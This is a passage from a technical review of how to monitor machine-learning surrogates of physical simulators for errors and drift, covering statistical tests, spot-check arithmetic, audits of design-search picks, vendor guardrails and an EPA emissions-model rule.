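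The surrogate predicts how much of each of six substances the surface absorbs or releases, with a variance for each prediction. If the variance is within a set tolerance, the flow solver uses the prediction. Otherwise the program runs the atomic simulation for those conditions, passes the result to the flow solver and retrains the surrogate. With a tolerance of zero, the program would simulate every query, and with an unlimited tolerance it would never retrain the surrogate.

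With a cautious tolerance, the total amounts deposited were typically within 10–20% of those from the direct connection, and the program needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer atomic simulations. It also reproduced a reversal in the trend of the amount deposited as the pressure of one of the substances increases.

Few simulations were enough because conditions are nearly the same at neighbouring points on the surface and at successive time steps, so one atomic run can be used for many queries. The atomic simulation takes up most of the running time, so the possible speed-up is not limited to a low value as it is in the stellar code. The reduction in atomic runs does not measure the overall speed-up, because it leaves out the time spent retraining. The check relies on the surrogate's own variance, so it could miss an abrupt change between the conditions already simulated.

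#### When retraining made things worse

Thümmler and Kuroda retrained their networks between runs instead of during them. They recorded the strange states the network had reached, computed the right answers with the solver, and added them to the training data. Over four rounds, the number of steps before a crash went from 102 to 150, 116, 286 and 163. Keeping the best network from each round and giving recent states more weight raised the number to 557.

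With a training penalty that makes the network less sensitive to its own previous outputs, one run lasted 2,625 steps, but five networks retrained from different seeds had a median run of 1,086 steps. The star takes 53,203 steps to reach the rebound.

After the rebound, the same retraining made all five networks worse, and the average run fell from 64 steps to 6. The researchers think that training on states from runs that were already failing made the networks less accurate on ordinary states.

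#### Errors caused by switching

Switching between a surrogate and a simulator can itself introduce errors. In *Will it blend?*, Tynes, Chard and colleagues (2025) simulated a small silicon crystal with one atom missing. At each step, their program computed the forces on the atoms either with density functional theory (DFT), which took about 4 seconds, or with two neural networks, which took about 0.2 seconds. It used the networks when their predictions differed by less than a threshold, which it adjusted according to recently observed errors.

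In the first test, the program ran DFT for 1,024 steps, trained the networks once, and then ran another 1,024 steps with a mixture of DFT and the networks. The crystal's density was within about 0.1% of the DFT result, and the run was 1.57 times faster. The speed-up could not exceed about 1.6, because the program used DFT for the whole first half and at least a fifth of the second, or at least 60% of all steps.

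But the crystal's volume had begun to oscillate rapidly, which did not happen with DFT alone. The forces jumped slightly at each switch, and the pressure-control method carries momentum from one step to the next, so the jumps kept affecting the motion. The oscillations did not appear with a method that depends only on the current pressure.

Tynes and colleagues then mixed the two sources of force,

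force = λ × (networks' force) + (1 − λ) × (DFT force),

and moved λ gradually between 0 and 1 over several steps. The program has to run DFT whenever λ is below 1, but the speed-up was still about 1.5 times. They measured how often a neighbouring atom hopped into the empty site, an event that depends on the detailed motion of many atoms.

| Method | Hops per picosecond | Difference from DFT |
|---|---|---|
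| DFT only | 2.68 | – |
| Abrupt switching | 5.06 | 89% too high |
| Gradual blending | 2.80 | 4% too high |

The version with abrupt switching had met its force-error target, so its own monitoring did not reveal that its hop rate was almost twice the true one. Tynes and colleagues found the error only by comparing that version with a run that used DFT at every step.

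## How is drift caught over months of use?

A stream of queries can change without any single query looking unusual. Suppose an engineer queries the toy surrogate evenly between 0 and 1, then starts a project that needs only values between 0.5 and 0.6. Every query is still inside the sampled range and close to a training point, so neither a range check nor a nearest-neighbour rule flags it. But all the queries now fall on the ramp that bridges the jump, so the average error rises from 0.065 to 0.25.

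A single alarm doesn't mean that the stream of queries has changed. A detector set to flag 1% of familiar queries raises about ten alarms a day on 1,000 of them. Twenty-five alarms in a day would be strong evidence of a change, because chance alone would produce that many on fewer than one day in 20,000. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) reviews models that engineers keep matched to a particular machine using its sensor data. It describes drift detection as accumulating evidence of a persistent change in inputs, outputs, residuals or the relation between input and output, rather than reacting to single errors.

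### Comparing recent inputs with old ones

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. For a single input variable, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shares of training inputs and recent inputs that lie below each value x. Its statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. If nothing has changed and the training set is much larger than the window of n recent queries, D exceeds 1.36/√n only about 5% of the time. That threshold is 0.136 for 100 recent queries. In the example, half the training inputs lie below 0.5 and none of the recent ones do, so D is 0.5.

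A longer window can detect smaller shifts, but it responds more slowly to large ones because old queries dilute the new data. A window of 50 queries has a threshold of 0.19, so it would usually miss a lasting shift with a gap of 0.05. A window of 740 queries lowers the threshold to 0.05. After the sudden move to values between 0.5 and 0.6, the short window would raise an alarm after about 20 new queries and the long one after about 74. A user can run both windows.

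Testing each input variable separately misses new combinations of ordinary values, as a range check does. A kernel two-sample test compares two sets of whole input vectors, measuring whether points within each set resemble one another more than they resemble points in the other. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that such tests can have little power when there are many input variables, so a real shift may go undetected.

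Training inputs can also be the wrong set to compare with. Developers often spread them evenly, while a design search concentrates on promising designs, so the test would raise an alarm every day from the start. It is better to compare with inputs from a period when the user checked the surrogate against the simulator and found it accurate. This also works for users who cannot see the training data.

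#### Testing every day

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is meant to be run once. If a user runs it every day on fresh queries from an unchanged stream, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79% after 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰) and 99% after 90. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) makes the general point that guarantees for a fixed sample size do not extend to continuous monitoring.

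One remedy treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed:

1. Give each new query a p-value between 0 and 1, based on how strange it is compared with earlier queries. If nothing has changed, the p-values spread evenly over that range.
2. Start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 2(1 − p) at each query. This factor averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread, so the expected stake never grows.
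3. Raise the alarm if the stake reaches 20. Ville's inequality limits the chance of this ever happening in an unchanged stream to 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts.

If the queries become unusual and p stays at 0.1, the stake grows by a factor of 1.8 with each query and passes 20 on the sixth. The stake tends to shrink in quiet periods, which delays a later alarm, so a practical monitor needs smaller bets.

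*WATCH* (2025) builds monitors of this kind on conformal prediction. It weights past cases to allow for mild changes in the inputs, so an alarm indicates either a more extreme input change or a changed relation between inputs and outputs. Detecting a changed relation requires true outputs.

The bets are fair only if the order of the queries carries no information. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines forecasting models that adapt after deployment, where successive scores can depend on one another. Surrogates have the same problem when queries come from a design search or a time-stepping simulation, because neighbouring queries are nearly identical. If each block of ten consecutive queries is nearly identical, 1,000 queries provide about as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and the threshold for D should be about three times higher.

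#### Errors on familiar inputs

A two-sample test on inputs cannot detect a surrogate's errors on familiar inputs, because it uses no true outputs. If queries to the toy surrogate stay evenly spread between 0 and 1, 4% of them fall in the dip, where the error is 1.0, but the test detects no change for as long as the surrogate is in use. Adding the surrogate's own outputs to the test would not help, since a fixed surrogate's outputs depend only on its inputs.

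The test also assumes that the relation between input and output is stable. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, this is typically impossible to verify without testing it explicitly. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) monitors the gradient of the training loss on newly observed data, which may reveal some changes before the prediction error rises. Computing this gradient requires the true outputs and the network's weights, so the method cannot be used on a black box.

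### Spot checks

A spot check runs the reference simulator on a randomly chosen query and compares the two answers. Suppose a share p of the surrogate's answers is bad. One random check finds a good answer with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all find good answers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one bad case, this must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

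For small p, this is roughly 3/p. The table also gives the simulation time for Verrinder and Markham's laser simulator, at 20 seconds per design, and for the wing simulations that NeuroForge audits, at about 25 minutes each.

| Share of bad answers | Checks needed | Laser simulator | Wing simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10 minutes | 12 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 20 minutes | 25 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5 days |
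| 0.1% | 2,995 | 17 hours | 52 days |

If 299 checks find no bad answer, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers are bad. The result applies to the period from which the user drew the queries. A user who makes ten checks a day would need six days for a 95% chance of noticing that the share of bad answers has risen from almost zero to 5%.

Many surrogates give some bad answers from the start, so a single bad answer is not evidence of drift. About 5% of the predictions for Bombardier's time-to-climb were bad. If 5% of a surrogate's predictions are bad, 100 random checks would turn up ten or more bad cases only 3% of the time, so ten is a reasonable alarm threshold. But if the share of bad predictions doubled to 10%, 100 checks would reach that threshold only 55% of the time.

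Users who already send flagged queries to the simulator should draw their spot checks from the unflagged ones. Simulating only flagged queries gives no information about the failures that the detector misses.

### Audits and licences for design searches

Random checks can mislead a user who acts only on a search's top pick, because the search tends to select designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates, as with Verrinder and Markham's lasers. If 1% of candidates are badly overestimated and the search covers 100, the top pick is one of them up to 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This upper limit assumes that the overestimated candidates always rank first.

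Ma and Zhao propose a different check in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (August 2026), an audit that imitates the search. In each round, the surrogate chooses the best of a fresh pool of candidates, and the auditor runs the simulator or experiment on that pick, called the champion. About 300 rounds without a failure show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of champions fail. The arithmetic is the same as for spot checks, but each round tests a case that the user would act on.

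The tests used problems where the true value of every candidate was known. One set of candidates was 1,728 conventional machine-learning models, each trained with different settings (hyperparameters). The other was the 15,625 small image-recognition networks in the NAS-Bench-201 collection, whose accuracies were already published.

On one hyperparameter task, two linear surrogates built by the same recipe overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates by more than the tolerance. Random checks could not have told them apart, yet in searches over 1,000 candidates, the first never overestimated its top-ranked candidate by that much and the second always did. Random checks can also lead to rejecting a safe surrogate. Another surrogate overestimated 4.8% of random candidates by more than the tolerance, but never its top-ranked candidate in a search. Guaranteeing a 1% failure rate for pools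 of 100 from random checks alone would require showing that at most 0.01% of candidates are overestimated by more than the tolerance, which takes about 30,000 checks with no such overestimate.

Ma and Zhao then fitted 432 surrogates and measured how much true value each search lost by trusting the surrogate's pick. For this comparison, the audit used two true evaluations per round to measure how often a fresh random candidate beat the champion by more than a set tolerance. The table shows how closely each diagnostic's ranking of the surrogates matched their ranking by loss.

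| Diagnostic | Hyperparameter tasks | NAS-Bench-201 |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.59–0.80 | 0.33–0.38 |
| Audit, 120 rounds | 0.81–0.94 | 0.80–0.90 |
| Audit, very many rounds | 0.89–0.99 | 0.96–0.97 |

With very many rounds, the audit measures nearly the same thing as the loss, so a strong match is unsurprising. The 120-round figures better reflect what a user would get.

#### What a licence promises

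A licence uses an audit to give a guarantee about future searches. In the version that Ma and Zhao recommend, the user audits 120 champions and takes the 12th lowest true value as a floor. With 95% confidence, a future champion's true value will be below the floor at most 20% of the time. The licence doesn't guarantee that the champion is the best candidate in the pool.

The audited floor and a conformal lower limit calibrated on 120 random candidates both aimed at a 20% failure rate. The conformal limit worked on fresh random candidates but failed for up to 99% of champions across 16 settings. The audited floor failed for at most 15% of champions in any setting.

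A licence applies to one trained surrogate, one objective and one way of generating candidates. To test the effect of changing the objective, Ma and Zhao took 12 surrogates trained to predict accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and used them to pick networks for two other datasets. The surrogates' global rank correlation with the true accuracies stayed near 0.64, so a user who monitored only this score would not have noticed the change.

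The old licences were void, because a minimum accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not guarantee any accuracy on a different dataset. Ma and Zhao audited the surrogates on the new objectives, again using 120 evaluations per licence. All 24 new licences held, with failure rates of 6–13%.

They call the global score blind to the change. It did miss the change in the predicted values, but the surrogates' ranking hardly suffered. The true accuracies on the three datasets have rank correlations of 0.93–0.97 with one another, so the same networks were good picks on all three. The flat score therefore reflected ranking quality fairly, and the experiment does not show whether it would have stayed flat if the change had harmed the picks.

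Ma and Zhao also changed the candidates by mixing in more designs from the weakest third. The old licences degraded slowly. The failure rate first passed 20% when the added weak designs made up 30% of the pool, and it reached 27% when they made up 60%. New audits restored the promise in all 48 cases. Users usually cannot measure how far their candidates have shifted, so they advise treating a licence as expired after any change.

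An audit requires true evaluations, and warning signs that don't use them were unreliable. For linear surrogates, the distance of the top ten picks from the training data identified bad surrogates with an AUROC of 0.97. For surrogates made of decision trees, the AUROC was 0.35, but that figure is based on only seven bad surrogates.

### When the simulator or the surrogate changes

A surrogate can become wrong without changing if its reference simulator changes. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in car design. Members of a team may use different solver versions, boundary conditions or turbulence constants. Even a new script for adding up the pressure over the car's surface can shift the computed drag enough to hide a real improvement.

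The surrogate can change too. A supplier that provides it through a web interface can replace the model without changing the format of its answers. A user can detect both kinds of change by replaying fixed inputs:

1. When accepting the surrogate, choose a few hundred inputs and store both its answers and the simulator's.
2. Send the same inputs to the surrogate every day and compare its answers with the stored ones.
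3. Rerun the simulator on them whenever its version, settings or post-processing change.

| Surrogate's answers | Simulator's answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Neither has changed on these inputs |
| Changed | Same | The supplier replaced the model, or someone altered how the software prepares its inputs |
| Same | Changed | The surrogate now imitates an outdated simulator |
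| Changed | Changed | Both have changed, and the old accuracy figures no longer apply |

The daily replay needs only query access and takes almost no time. At 0.015 milliseconds per design, the laser surrogate would answer 300 queries in under 5 milliseconds. If a surrogate gives slightly different answers each time, for example because it uses dropout, the user has to fix the random seed or compare averages. Different hardware can also change the last few decimal places, so the comparison needs a tolerance. But differences that small can matter in a closed loop, as they did in Thümmler and Kuroda's simulation.

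Replaying a fixed set of inputs reveals only changes that affect those inputs. If a new model differs from the old one on 1% of the input space, a random sample of 299 inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one that shows the difference. The user should add inputs on which the surrogate has failed before, and keep the set private so that the supplier cannot tune the model to it. Replay cannot detect a change in the user's queries, or an error the surrogate has had from the start.

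Once a change is confirmed, the user has to decide when a retrained surrogate may replace the old one. *A Streaming Sparse Cholesky Method for Derivative-Informed Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2025) does not deploy an updated surrogate if its error on a standard test set is higher than the current one's. If the error rises for a fixed number of consecutive updates, the program retrains the surrogate from scratch. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* describes running the new model beside the old one and letting the new one influence decisions only after validation.

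After a simulator upgrade, the user must first recompute the test set's answers with the new version. Otherwise the test would reject a surrogate that correctly follows the new simulator and accept an outdated one.

### Guardrails in industrial software

PhysicsNeMo is NVIDIA's toolkit for building machine-learning models of physical systems. Its *Guardrails* documentation describes four kinds of check and marks the whole feature as experimental.

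| Check | What it examines | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry guardrail | 22 features of a 3D shape, such as its position, size and surface area | Labels the shape OK, "warn" or "reject" |
| Embedded guard | The model's internal summary of the shape, and global inputs such as air speed | Prints a warning and continues |
| Equation residuals | Conservation of mass and balance of forces in the predicted flow | Gives the user a map to inspect |
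| Ensemble variance | Disagreement between several trained models, or between several meshes of one shape | Gives the user a map to inspect |

The geometry guardrail fits a density model to the training shapes. In NVIDIA's example, it warns when a new shape scores above the 99th percentile of the training shapes' scores and rejects the shape above the 99.9th. The features are designed to change when a shape is moved, rotated or enlarged, so the check can catch a car supplied in the wrong units or facing the wrong way.

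The embedded guard comes with only one network so far, GeoTransolver. During training, it stores the range of the global inputs and a summary of each shape. In use, it warns if a shape's average distance from its ten nearest stored summaries exceeds 1.5 times the 99th percentile found in training. It never stops the run, so in an automated study like Bombardier's, the warnings would help only if somebody read the log or programmed the software to act on them.

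All four checks test one query at a time. A user could also use the geometry guardrail to detect drift across many queries, by tracking the share of shapes that score above the 99th percentile. That share should be about 1% for familiar shapes, so a lasting rise above it is evidence that the shapes have changed.

Penk (2025), in *Building reliable and trustworthy surrogate models*, describes a two-step check at the bearing maker Schaeffler, whose surrogates replace slow simulations run in the program Bearinx. The first step flags load cases that are far from the training data or closer to simulations that failed to converge than to successful ones. Its distance measure gives little weight to inputs that hardly correlate with the output, which should avoid some of the false alarms that Wade and Teferra found with a convex hull. In the second step, another network predicts whether the surrogate's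 error will exceed a limit set by the user. Penk rejected ensembles because their disagreement gave no useful warning on noise-free simulation data. Like NVIDIA's guardrails, Schaeffler's check is applied to each query separately.

### Reporting standards and a binding rule

The Surrogate Model Reporting Standard, a non-binding 2025 proposal by Semenova and colleagues, covers how developers sample their data, choose a model and evaluate it. In Semenova's earlier version, none of the four checklists includes monitoring after release. Her review of 20 published surrogates found that few came with uncertainty estimates and that most evaluations relied on average point-by-point errors. A completed report would still help users monitor a surrogate, because it would describe the training inputs needed for a range check or two-sample test.

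Regulators have set stricter requirements in at least one field. Some US power plants and factories use a model to predict their pollutant emissions from readings such as fuel flow and temperature, instead of measuring the gas in the chimney. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Performance Specification 16* (2017) sets the rules for these models and applies to systems installed after 24 April 2009. The model may be based on physics or fitted to data, and its predictions are checked against physical measurements.

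| When | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Before use | Declare the allowed range of every input, and pass at least 27 comparisons at three operating levels if the model will be used to prove continual compliance |
| Every day | Check the sensors that supply the inputs |
| Every quarter without a yearly test | Make at least three 30-minute comparisons with a portable analyser or reference method |
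| Every year | Make at least nine comparisons with the reference method |
| After a failed test or a significant change to the process | Certify the model again |

Predictions outside the declared input ranges do not count as evidence of compliance. If the developer fitted the model by regression, the operator must also make the training data available. A black box fitted this way would therefore not qualify if its supplier kept the training data secret.

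The yearly test computes the relative accuracy,

(|average difference| + t·s/√n) / average reference value,

where n is the number of comparisons, s is the standard deviation of the differences and t is 2.306 for nine comparisons. If the model differs from the measurements by 4 parts per million on average, with s = 3 and an average measurement of 120, the result is (4 + 2.3)/120, or 5.3%. The limit at that concentration is 10%. The second term penalises erratic models and small samples.

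This schedule suits gradual drift better than rare failures. A plant that does the minimum makes 18 comparisons a year, which gives a 95% chance of including a bad prediction only if at least about 15% of predictions are bad. Even a bad prediction that is included can be missed, because the rule applies to the average. If one of three quarterly predictions is 20% too high and the other two are exact, the average is about 7% too high and the model passes.
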